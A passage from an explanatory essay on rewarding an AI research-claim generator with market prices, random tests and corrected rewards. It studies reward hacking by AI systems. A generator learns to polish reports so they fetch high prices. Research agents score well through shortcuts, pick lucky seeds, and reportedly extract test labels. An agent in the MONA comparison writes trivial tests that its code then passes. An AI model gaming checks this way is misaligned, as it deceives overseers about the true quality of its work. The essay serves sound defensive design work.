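where the signal is how good a report looks and quality averages zero. The traders can't see the polish in a particular report, but they know how much to expect. They subtract that amount and multiply the rest by a weight b, which allows for noise (this b has nothing to do with the market maker's constant). If the generator adds an amount of polish a, at a cost of c·a²/2, its payoff is

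b(signal − expected polish) − c·a²/2.

More polish raises the price at a rate of b and the cost at a rate of c·a, so the generator does best where these rates are equal, at a = b/c. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, it adds 0.5 of polish at a cost of 0.125. The traders expect this much polish and subtract its effect on the price, so the average price is the same as it would be without polish, and the generator gains nothing for the cost.

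The generator still can't do better by stopping. This table gives its payoff for a report of average quality:

| | No polish | Polish of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders expect no polish | 0 | 0.125 |
| Traders expect polish of 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

In both rows, polishing yields 0.125 more. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

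Reinforcement learning would produce the same result without any planning by the generator. If traders lower the price of every report on a task by the same amount to allow for expected polish, the most polished report still gets the highest price, and the update reinforces it. In training, polishing a report would usually take time and computing that could have gone into experiments.

Better evidence can make this worse, because traders rightly give more weight to reports with less noise, so each bit of polish increases the reward more. With b = 0.9, the generator spends 0.405 on polish, more than three times as much as before. But if traders can see logs that record how much effort went into presentation, they can deduct the actual amount of polish in each report, and polishing no longer increases the reward. Stein's result depends on outsiders being unable to observe what the managers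 do.

In the original model, managers raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by spending less on looking after customers. Each year they sell a fraction π of their shares. If r is the return that shareholders require and α is the weight that the market puts on the latest earnings, managers keep shifting earnings forward until the last unit gained today costs

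(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

next year. With r = 0.10 and α = 0.2, a manager who never sells shares stops when the cost reaches 1.10, which is efficient. A manager who sells a tenth of their shares each year goes on to 1.47. As π approaches 1, the cost the manager will accept grows without limit. A generator whose only reward is the current price is in that position, because it has no stake in what happens later.

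### What company earnings can show

Stein's model shows that a manager who cares about the share price can have a reason to inflate earnings even if investors can't be fooled systematically. Many economists had thought otherwise, and rejected the idea that high share prices lead managers to neglect the long term. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers neglect it when they own little stock and their pay depends on accounting earnings, or when they misunderstand what drives share prices.

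Whether managers behave this way is harder to establish. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The survey shows that American executives cared about the share price, but not that they damaged their companies to raise it. Another study found that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, which Jensen took as evidence that managers have no reason to hold back on investment. Stein replies that managers who hold back accept only unusually profitable projects, so investors should be especially pleased when these managers announce one.

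The case of Analog Devices, an American semiconductor company that invested in small technology firms, fits the model better. Until 1985, its reported earnings mostly excluded those firms' losses. An accounting change then required it to include their expenses. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and was $6.1 million in 1987, while spending on its own research kept growing. This is one company, and it may have had other reasons to invest less.

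None of this evidence compares managers by how much of their pay depends on the share price, so it doesn't directly show that share-based pay causes manipulation. Stein warns that accounting data are poorly suited to finding the problem, because managers are least likely to cut investments that appear clearly in the accounts. A laboratory can test for the problem more directly by training two generators, one on the price and one on outcomes, and comparing how often their claims are true.

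Generators also differ from managers in ways that could make the problem larger or smaller. Managers risk lawsuits and their reputations if they go too far, and many keep some of their shares for years. A generator trained on the price has none of these restraints. But a laboratory can log everything its generator does, which investors can't do with a manager.

### When the price decides what the laboratory tests

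In these examples, the price only forecasts an outcome. A laboratory with more claims than it can test will also want to use prices to choose which to test, and this changes what traders can earn.

Suppose the laboratory tests only claims whose final price is at least 0.60 and refunds all trades on the rest. The trader who gives the learning-rate claim a 0.45 probability makes no profit by selling until the price is 0.45, because the laboratory then cancels the test and refunds the trades. If the trader stops selling at 0.60, the laboratory runs the test and the trader gains 3.7 on average. The price then stays 0.15 too high unless somebody else sells.

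*Strategic Information Revelation and Capital Allocation* describes a related effect in stock markets. Managers who know little about their own company's prospects would like to learn from its share price. But informed traders who take this into account find trading less profitable, so they trade less, and the price carries the least information when managers most need it.

Low prices can be even harder to correct. Suppose a claim has a price of 0.20 but a 70% chance of being true. A trader who knows this has to raise the price to 0.60 before the laboratory will test the claim, which costs 69.3. With only 40 to spend, the trader can raise it to just 0.46, so the claim goes untested and the trade is refunded. The other traders then have no outcome to learn from. Since the generator's reward for such claims stays low, training also leads it to produce fewer of them.

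A high price can become accurate by influencing what gets funded. Suppose traders bet on whether a project will produce a paper, and the laboratory funds projects priced above 0.50. The project has a 0.70 chance of producing a paper with funding and a 0.30 chance without it. A price of 0.70 is then correct because it leads to funding, but a price of 0.30 would also have been correct because the project would have gone unfunded. Either way, the outcome seems to confirm the traders' judgment. Funding can't make a false scientific claim true, but it can pay for repeated attempts until one appears to succeed.

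If the laboratory uses prices to decide where help is needed, there may be no price that matches a project's chance of success. Suppose it assigns an extra engineer to every project priced below 0.50, and the engineer raises a project's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.80. A price of 0.30 is then too low, because the project gets an engineer and its chance rises to 0.80, while a price of 0.80 is too high, because the project gets no engineer and its chance stays at 0.30. Bernanke and Woodford raised this problem in 1997 for central banks that use private forecasts of inflation to set policy, and Bond, Goldstein and Prescott raised it in 2010 for decision-makers who act on share prices.

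### Markets that chose research projects

In autumn 2025, the AI safety start-up Geodesic let a market choose which research projects it would mentor in MARS, a program in Cambridge, England, that trains newcomers to AI safety research. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) invited anyone to trade on nine proposals from three groups of mentors, and promised to run the proposal with the best forecast in each group. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's idea of choosing whichever action a market predicts will turn out best. The traders used play money on the same site as Sempere. The case shows how prices can guide research decisions, but it doesn't show what training on prices would do, because no AI generator was involved.

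Each proposal had markets on five outcomes:

1. Within six months, the team publishes a post on the forum LessWrong that gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month.
2. If there is a post, it gets at least 150 upvotes in that time.
3. The team puts a paper online within nine months.
4. If there is a paper, one of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts it within six months.
5. If there is a paper, other papers cite it at least ten times within a year.

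Geodesic ranked the proposals by the plain average of the five probabilities. One trader pointed out that this could favor a project that was unlikely to produce a paper. Project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance each of being accepted and of getting ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and get ten citations. B scores higher (20 + 100 + 100 versus 80 + 50 + 50), although on average A would achieve 1.6 of the three outcomes and B only 0.6. The organizers confirmed that B would win. They kept the rule because it was easy to follow and because they thought a small team could fairly easily produce a paper in nine months.

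A commenter on Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* cited Goodhart's law and warned that measuring success by upvotes would encourage people to exploit the forum's voting system. JasonB, one of the organizers, replied that the mentors gained nothing extra from upvotes and that, with so few ideas, choosing the ones likely to make popular posts wouldn't do much harm. That defense is reasonable for a choice among two to four proposals, but it wouldn't apply to a generator that writes thousands of proposals and trains on their forecasts.

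The projects chosen through the market were on goal crystallization (whether a model that only pretends to accept its training keeps its original goals), models' ability to monitor their own predictions, and models that resist generalizing beyond their training tasks.

According to *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, the team shut down the first of these projects with almost no useful findings. The post says they missed a paper that should have warned them the project was much harder than they thought. The paper appeared while they were preparing the proposal, so traders could have found it too and bet against the project. Perhaps some did, but a project needed only the best average in its group to win. One project's outcome also isn't enough to tell whether its price was too high. The upvote criteria didn't require a successful project, so a popular enough post about the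 failure could have met them if it came out in time.

The third project produced a paper, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, in which Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) thank the MARS program for its support. It appeared in July 2026, about seven months after the program began. That met the nine-month limit, but the deadlines for conference acceptance and citations run into 2027. The outcome of the second project is less clear.

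Even after all the markets on the chosen projects resolve, they won't show whether the market chose well. Geodesic canceled the markets on the other six proposals, and nobody will know how those projects would have done under the same program. A commenter had asked whether the organizers would choose some projects at random, which would have allowed a fairer comparison. JasonB said no, partly because the mentors were also trading. Mentors' trades add private knowledge to the prices, which can improve the forecasts, but they don't show how rejected projects would have done.

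*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes an earlier experiment with a similar shortage of outcomes. Its author opened markets on the results of randomized trials they might run on themselves, then ran two of the trials and scored both markets. One bit of evidence would double the odds in futarchy's favor, and the author calls the method used to calculate the 0.836 bits "very bad statistical practice".

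## Paying for resolved outcomes: delay, random tests and corrected rewards

A laboratory doesn't have to leave the correction of prices to traders. It can build the outcomes of claims into the generator's reward. Take the claims priced at 0.80 in the example of the thousand claims, of which only 40% were true after training. There are at least four ways to reward such a claim:

1. The laboratory waits until the claim resolves, then gives a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
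2. It gives 0.80 at once and corrects the payment at resolution, adding 0.20 if the claim is true and taking back 0.80 if it is false.
3. It tests some of the claims, trains the generator only on those, and retrains the pricing models on the same outcomes.
4. It tests a random share of the claims and gives every claim its price as a reward, with a large correction for those it tested.

With any of these designs, the average reward should be 0.40 instead of 0.80. They differ in how many tests they need, how late the outcomes arrive and how noisy the rewards are.

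### What happens during the wait

Suppose claims take 90 days to resolve and the laboratory updates the generator every week. If it rewards the generator using the current price and corrects the reward when the claim resolves, then at any time about 13 updates (90/7) are based on claims that haven't resolved yet.

Suppose polished reports start at 1% of the generator's output and each weekly update doubles their odds. They pass half of the output after seven updates and reach 99% after 13. The first corrections arrive at that point, but they concern claims from the first week, when only 1% of reports were polished. The laboratory won't see the outcomes of claims made when polished reports passed half of the output until about week 20.

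Waiting for claims to resolve before giving any reward avoids training on unverified prices, but it either slows training or makes it rely on old claims. If the laboratory stops training while it waits, it gets about four updates a year. If it updates every week with whatever outcomes have come in, each update uses claims that the generator wrote 13 updates earlier.

Reinforcement learning normally uses answers the model has just written. With older answers, it has to account for how much more or less likely the current model is to write them. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison method described earlier, does this. For each token, GRPO divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the model that wrote the answer. With the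 paper's settings, it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than 20% in the direction the reward favors.

This works for small changes. An exact adjustment would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a claim, and the product quickly becomes very large or very small. If training has made each token of a 500-token claim 1% more likely, the whole claim is 145 times as likely. A late outcome then gets either an enormous weight or, if the generator has stopped writing such claims, almost none.

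The laboratory could also go back to the generator it saved 13 weeks ago and retrain it with the real outcomes. That undoes the damage but discards most of the training since then. When a test takes only a couple of hours, as in LM2LM, the training code can wait for the result.

### A reward that random tests correct

Testing every claim is often too expensive, but a laboratory can test a random share and still get the right reward on average. Let p be the price and Y the outcome, 1 for true and 0 for false. The outcome equals the price plus the price's error:

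Y = p + (Y − p).

The laboratory knows p for every claim but learns the error only for claims it tests. If it tests each claim with a known probability π, it can count every error it finds 1/π times, so that the tested claims stand in for the untested ones. With A = 1 for a tested claim and A = 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

r = p + (A/π)(Y − p).

The table shows this calculation for a claim with a price of 0.8, a 0.4 chance of being true and a test probability of 0.1.

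| | Chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Tested and true | 0.04 | 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Tested and false | 0.06 | 0.8 − 10 × 0.8 = −7.2 |

The average is 0.72 + 0.112 − 0.432 = 0.40, the claim's real chance of being true. This holds for any price p because A is 1 with probability π, so A/π averages 1, and a claim with truth probability q earns an average reward of p + (q − p) = q. A polished report with an 8% chance of being true earns 0.08 on average, whether the pricing models give it 0.80 or 0.99.

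The laboratory has to set the price and the test probability before it randomly selects claims to test, and the generator must not be able to predict the selection. The laboratory also can't let a pricing model reprice a claim after learning its outcome. Repricing would remove the pricing error from the formula for the tested claim, while similar untested claims would keep their high prices.

### How accurate prices reduce the noise

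The corrected reward is right on average, but a single reward can be far off. For a claim with truth probability q, its variance is

q(1 − q) + ((1 − π)/π) × average of (Y − p)².

The first term comes from the outcome, and the second from testing only some claims. The average of (Y − p)² is the Brier score, so more accurate forecasts reduce the noise in the reward.

If the price and the truth probability are both 0.8 and the laboratory tests a tenth of the claims, the variance of the corrected reward is 0.16 + 9 × 0.16 = 1.6. The laboratory could instead ignore the price and give a reward of 10 for each claim that it tests and finds true, and 0 for every other claim. This reward also averages 0.8, but its variance is 7.36.

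This advantage disappears once the generator exploits the price. With a price of 0.8 and a truth probability of 0.4, both methods have a variance of 3.84. For polished claims that are true 8% of the time, using the price raises the variance to 5.4, compared with 0.8 for paying tested outcomes alone. The average reward stays correct in every case.

Comparing with 7.36 overstates the benefit of an accurate price, because using a constant 0.8 for p would give the same variance of 1.6. Prices do better than a constant only if they distinguish true claims from false ones. If half of the claims have a 0.9 chance of being true and half have a 0.1 chance, accurate prices have a Brier score of 0.09, while a constant 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters of research claims are far from reaching 0.09. A Brier score of 0.20, the Center for Open Science's threshold for a workable method, would cut the noise from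 testing by only a fifth compared with a constant 0.5.

Retraining the pricing models on the outcomes can help much more. Suppose polished reports are true 8% of the time, plain reports of weak results are true 30% of the time, and the laboratory wants the rewards to show that the polished reports are worse. If polished reports are still priced at 0.80, the difference in average reward reaches two standard errors after about 620 claims of each type, of which about 62 are tested. If retraining has lowered their price to 0.08, it takes about 23 tests of each type.

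Very low test rates make the corrections useless. LM2LM ran about 100 new proposals out of some 24,600. At that rate, the correction would multiply each pricing error by 246, so a false claim priced at 0.80 would earn about −196 if tested. Such a small number of outcomes is better used to improve the predictor.

### How ordinary training code can undo the correction

Developers often cap rewards to keep training stable. If the code limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the 2.8 in the example becomes 1 and the −7.2 becomes −1. The average reward is then 0.70 instead of 0.40, so the cap removes three-quarters of the correction.

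Standard GRPO also weakens the corrections that come from testing, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four polished claims priced at 0.80 and four plain ones priced at 0.30. If the laboratory tests each claim with 10% probability, it tests none of the eight in 43% of such groups. The standard deviation is then 0.25, and every polished claim gets an advantage of +1. If the laboratory instead tests one polished claim and finds it false, the standard deviation rises to 2.56, so GRPO divides the correction by a number about ten times larger than the one it uses in untested groups.

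Averaged over all possible tests, the update still favors the polished claims, even though their corrected reward averages 0.08 and the plain claims' reward averages 0.30. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update favor the plain claims.

Turtel and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a forecaster on outcomes. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrank the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Removing the division also made some answers mix Chinese with English or turn into gibberish. Penalties for such text made both problems less common. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* also leaves out the division.

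Testing whole groups helps when the laboratory trains only on tested claims. If it tests each claim independently with a 10% chance, only 19% of groups of eight will have at least two tested claims to compare. Testing all eight claims in a random tenth of the groups keeps each claim's chance at 10% and lets the laboratory compare all eight claims in every tested group.

### Prediction-powered inference

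Statisticians use the same correction to estimate averages from many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. They call it prediction-powered inference, a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For research claims, the estimate of the truth rate would be

average outcome of tested claims + λ × (average price of untested claims − average price of tested claims).

Suppose 45% of the tested claims are true, but by chance their average price is 0.70, against 0.65 for the untested claims. With λ = 1, the estimate subtracts the full 0.05 price difference from 0.45, giving 0.40, while with λ = 0 it stays at 0.45. Because the laboratory chooses which claims to test at random, the price difference averages zero over repeated draws, so any λ set in advance gives an unbiased estimate.

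The reward can apply the same weight λ to the price, giving r = λp + (A/π)(Y − λp). A laboratory that distrusts its prices can lower λ without adding bias. For the claims priced at 0.8 and true 40% of the time, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the reward's variance from 3.84 to 2.4.

The closest use in reinforcement learning appears to be the method in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It trains language models with a few trusted rewards, such as human judgments, and many rewards from a "teacher" model. Both sources score the same answers for a random subset of the questions, which shows the teacher's bias. The largest experiments, including one that used GRPO on grade-school mathematics, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model. *ABC-Align* reports better results than earlier methods that combine the two kinds of labels. The experiments involved no research claims or markets,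 and the method assumes that trusted rewards are available at each step, so it doesn't address delay.

The paper also proves that extra predictions can't replace tests. With n trusted labels, the variance of an unbiased update can't fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation that the teacher's labels don't explain. A laboratory that tests 100 claims therefore can't reduce the variance of an unbiased update below S/100, even if it prices a million more claims.

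Frankel and colleagues go below the limit by accepting some bias. If B is the teacher's bias, their method gives the trusted correction a weight of

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

when predictions are plentiful. The formula applies to the direction of an update, but single numbers show how it behaves. With S = 0.24 and n = 10, a bias of 0.40 gives a weight of 0.87, and a bias of 0.05 gives a weight of only 0.09. In both cases, a bias of about 0.05 remains. This reduces the error of a single update, but it carries a risk over a long training run, because noise tends to average out over many updates while a bias keeps pushing in the same direction. An appendix to the paper describes a variant in which the bias shrinks to zero over time.

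### Which claims to test

Testing the claims with the highest prices is a quick way to find overpricing, as LM2LM's comparison with random tests suggested. But if the laboratory tests only claims priced at 0.60 or more, every claim below that price earns exactly its price. A generator with a weak result then does best to polish the report until the price reaches 0.59. It earns 0.59 even if such reports are true only 8% of the time, and tests of higher-priced claims can't reveal the overpricing.

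Every claim therefore needs some chance of a test. The laboratory can still test high-priced claims more often by raising the probability of a test with the price, starting from a fixed minimum. For example, it could test 5% of claims priced at 0.50 or less and raise the probability steadily from there to 30% at a price of 1, so that a claim priced at 0.80 has a 20% chance. After training, the generator in the example writes 225 claims priced at 0.80 and 775 priced at 0.30. On average, the laboratory would test 45 of the claims priced at 0.80 and 39 of those priced at 0.30. If it used the same budget to test all claims at the same rate, it would test only 19 of those priced at 0.80.

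The corrected reward stays right on average as long as the code uses each claim's own test probability. The code multiplies errors by 5 for claims priced at 0.80 and by 20 for those priced at 0.30. The larger multiplier adds noise, so the variance from testing, summed over all claims, is about 25% higher than with equal test rates. To minimize this variance, the laboratory would make each test probability proportional to the square root of the price's average squared error. In this example, it would test claims priced at 0.80 only 1.4 times as often as those priced at 0.30. Testing them four times as often makes sense if the laboratory cares more about catching a new trick early than about reducing noise.

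Unequal test rates can also skew a generator's training. Suppose a claim earns 1 if it is tested and true, and 0 if it is false or untested. A polished claim that is true 8% of the time, with a 20% chance of being tested, earns 0.016 on average. A plain claim that is true 30% of the time, with a 5% chance of being tested, earns 0.015. Training would still slightly favor the polished claim. The laboratory can prevent this by dividing each reward by the probability of a test or by leaving untested claims out of the comparison.

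### The same requirement in decision markets

Markets that guide a choice between actions, such as Geodesic's, are called decision markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. A trader believes that the right figures are 70% and 80%, so the trader can earn money only by correcting A's price. Only trades on the developer who is hired count, so this correction earns money only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has an incentive to push B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A, whom the trader believes to be the worse developer.

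Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make traders report honestly if the organizer always picks the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extend this to any decision rule that gives some action no chance of being chosen. They argue that if two traders disagree only about an action the organizer will never take, no outcome can show which of them is right, so no payment can give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

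The solution is to choose the action at random, giving every action at least a small chance, and to divide each trader's score by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a 10% chance is taken, the score is multiplied by ten, so a trader's average payment doesn't depend on how likely each action was to be chosen. The corrected reward divides by π in the same way.

It also removes the trader's reason to stop selling at 0.60, which was to keep the laboratory from canceling the test. Suppose the laboratory tests claims with a final price below 0.60 with probability 0.1, and multiplies the trader's gains and losses by ten when it does. Selling until the price is 0.45 now gains 8.3 on average, the same as if the test were certain. But if the test is run, the trader gains 452 or loses 368, and the most the laboratory can lose on a market opened at 0.50 rises from 69 to 693. Chen and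 colleagues prove that the possible loss grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero.

An organizer who picks actions at random must sometimes take a bad one, such as hiring the weaker developer. A laboratory that only chooses what to test risks much less, because an unpromising test wastes at most the resources used to run it.

Later work applied the idea in other settings. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) uses traded contracts and notes that traders don't need to know the organizer's rule, as long as they trust that it gives every action some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses simulations to study learning agents trained on such scores. As a partial exception, *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a lender can always choose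 the borrowers most likely to repay and still get honest reports, if the people reporting are uncertain enough about who will be chosen. That uncertainty can't replace random tests in the corrected reward, which needs a known test probability above zero for every claim.

### Spot checks in peer grading

Pricing models also need an incentive to examine the evidence. A laboratory might reward them for agreeing with one another, since agreement is easy to measure. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyzed this problem for students who grade each other's essays. Students rewarded for agreement can base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length or formatting, without reading it. Pricing models could similarly agree on a research claim's price by judging how polished it looks.

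The paper compares such schemes with a simple spot check. A teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant on those essays and a fixed amount on the rest. The check has to be frequent enough that

check probability × (reward with effort − reward without effort) ≥ cost of effort.

Suppose a student values the effort of reading an essay at 1 point, and reading it raises the average reward in a check from 10 to 20. Checking 10% of the essays is then enough to make up for the effort, whatever the other students do. The paper proves that, under conditions met by all the agreement schemes it examines, adding rewards for agreement never lowers the number of checks needed and can raise it. With those rewards, the checks must also be strong enough to break up a group that has settled on judging by appearance.

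Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, show that a teaching assistant can make fewer checks if the chance of a check depends on the grade reported. Their model has two grades, and a student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the report and agrees with it. Suppose 75% of essays look good to a careful grader, two careful graders agree 80% of the time (65% both good, 15% both bad), and effort costs 2% of the reward. With the same check rate for every report, the assistant would have to check 40% of them, because a lazy student who always answers "good" is usually right. With separate rates, checking 5.7% of "good" reports and 17.1% of "bad" ones is enough for a single grader, which averages 8.6% of all reports.

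The rarer grade gets more checks, so a student earns more by noticing a bad essay. A laboratory could use the same approach to reward pricing models for examining claims. But the generator's corrected reward is divided by π so that the check rate does not affect the average reward.

### Training the pricing models on outcomes

Turtel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that training on outcomes can improve forecasters. Their 14-billion-parameter model, mentioned earlier, learned from its Brier scores. For each Polymarket question, it read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. *FutureWorld* describes all 110,000 of the model's training questions as Polymarket events, but a program generated 100,000 of them for a second set of experiments.

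The researchers didn't have to wait for outcomes, because the questions had already resolved. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, since repeated exposure taught it the answers. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
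| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the small model more accurate than o1, a leading model at the time, but the market was still much more accurate. In a simulation where each model bet one share against the market price on every question, the trained model earned $52 and o1 earned $39, after trading costs of one cent per bet. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still have information that the price doesn't reflect.

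An earlier project, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), had a model write pairs of forecasts and fine-tuned it to prefer the one closer to the outcome. It compared the result with models trained on randomly assigned outcomes, to test whether any improvement came from the real outcomes or from the extra material. Later work sought more questions and better evidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news, and *FutureWorld* uses questions that are still open.

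In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for its own evidence during training. Training improved calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference could easily be luck, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

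Replaying old questions works for a forecaster because the forecaster's answers don't affect which questions people asked. But a claim generator writes new claims, and an archive has no outcomes for those.

### Cost, delay, bias and noise

The table compares the designs for claims that take 90 days to resolve, with weekly updates. In designs where the laboratory tests only some claims, it tests a random tenth of them. The variance is per claim written and assumes a price of 0.8, with the claim's probability of being true at either 0.8 (accurate) or 0.4 (exploited). Training only on tested claims uses a tenth as many rewards, so the table multiplies the variance of those rewards by ten.

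| Design | Claims tested | Delay | Bias | Variance, accurate price | Variance, exploited price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | None | None | The full overpricing gap | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for every outcome | All | 90 days | None in the reward, but outcomes describe an older generator | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Pay the price now, correct later | All | None for the price, 90 days for the correction | The overpricing gap in about 13 updates at any time | 0.16 after correction | 0.24 after correction |
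| Train only on tested claims, retrain pricing models | A tenth | 90 days | None with random tests; otherwise depends on which claims the laboratory tests | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Corrected reward with random tests | A tenth | 90 days | None if every claim has a known chance of a test | 1.6 | 3.84 |

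## When outcomes are slow, unclear or open to manipulation

A laboratory that tests claims at random can make a claim's average reward equal the claim's chance of resolving as true. But a claim resolves as true when it passes a test that somebody designed, and a generator trained on outcomes learns to write claims that pass the test, whether or not they are true.

Suppose a generator claims that some extra training data makes a language model better at answering science questions, but the data happens to contain many of the test questions and their answers. A second team repeats the training with the same data and finds the same gain. The claim resolves as true, though the model does no better on new questions. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant effect in the same direction, and that criterion can't detect a flaw that both teams share.

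### Passing a test without solving the problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a research problem with a clear score. A small language model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model is trained on those labels. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning published methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

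On two other datasets, the agents found ways to score well without making progress on the problem. One task was to judge whether answers to math problems were correct, and the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often right. The other was to judge programs that several language models had written. The agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups had more errors. These tricks don't use the small teacher's labels, so they wouldn't help anyone supervise a stronger model.

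Some methods that did address the problem failed to carry over to other data or another model. Wen and colleagues tried two methods from the chat data on math and programming data, where one worked on both and the other only on math. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The half-point gain was within the noise, though they suspect that a better way of reading the model's preferences might have helped. A claim that the method improves Claude Sonnet 4 would have failed this test, even though a claim about its score on the chat data would have resolved as true.

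A generator can also influence the test itself. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspace and scored predictions on a separate server, but the agents could submit as often as they liked and picked lucky random seeds. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was very low, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic has since reported that Claude can also cheat by extracting test labels from such a server.

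If the generator writes the criterion for its own claim, it can choose a benchmark where it already expects a gain. If a language model resolves claims by reading reports, a polished report can mislead it just as it misleads the pricing models. Suppose polished claims are true 8% of the time, but the resolver accepts 80%. Random tests then show no error in a price of 0.80, and the corrected reward stays at 0.80. The laboratory can prevent much of this by writing the criterion, keeping the test data and running the deciding experiment itself.

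### Claims that one training run can't settle

Claims about a language model's error, such as the learning-rate claim, are among the easiest to resolve. People may disagree about how many training runs are enough, but they agree on what to measure.

Suppose a generator claims that a training method will stop models from deceiving users, including models built three years from now. Researchers can't test those future models yet. They also have no agreed test for deception, and a model that deceives well might pass any test for it.

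A laboratory can still run partial tests. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude worked on one failure at a time and measured its progress on public benchmarks. It closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

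Anthropic then tested the best methods under conditions Claude had not optimized for. They still worked on benchmarks Claude had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

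These results suggest that methods Claude develops on small models can also work on models several times larger and on unfamiliar benchmarks. They don't show that the improvements will last, because Anthropic did not test whether they survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic also notes that Petri and similar evaluations are only proxies for misbehavior in real use. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and it may have missed some.

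A partial test can still give strong evidence about whether a method will work on later models. Suppose half of all proposed methods would. Of these, 90% pass a partial test today, while 30% of the other methods pass. A pass then raises the chance that a method will work on later models from 0.50 to 0.75, and a failure lowers it to about 0.13. But if the laboratory rewards passes, the generator learns to write methods that pass. Once 90% of the methods that won't work on later models also pass, a pass leaves the chance at 0.50. Withheld benchmarks stay informative for longer if the laboratory never uses them to train the generator or choose among its methods.

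The laboratory should also word the claim to match the test. A claim that a method "closes at least half of the gap on withheld benchmarks, on a model four times larger" can resolve this month. If the laboratory used the same test to resolve the claim about models three years away, the pricing models would learn to forecast whether methods pass the test. In the example, their average price would be 0.60 even though only half of the methods last.

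### Rewarding each step before its outcome

Rewarding outcomes can be risky even when they arrive quickly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on outcomes can teach an agent long plans that people don't understand, including plans whose early steps undermine the checks on later ones. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent one step at a time.

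In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action *a* in a situation *s* is the one with the highest value of

reward(*s*, *a*) + expected sum of all later rewards.

Under MONA, it is the one with the highest value of

reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. If a first step is useful only because it sets up a later trick, the agent earns nothing extra for it unless the overseer happens to think that the step looks useful. The agent therefore has no reason to learn long plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

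Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | The agent writes correct but trivial tests, then code that passes them without solving the problem | The agent writes better tests, and its code does better on hidden tests |
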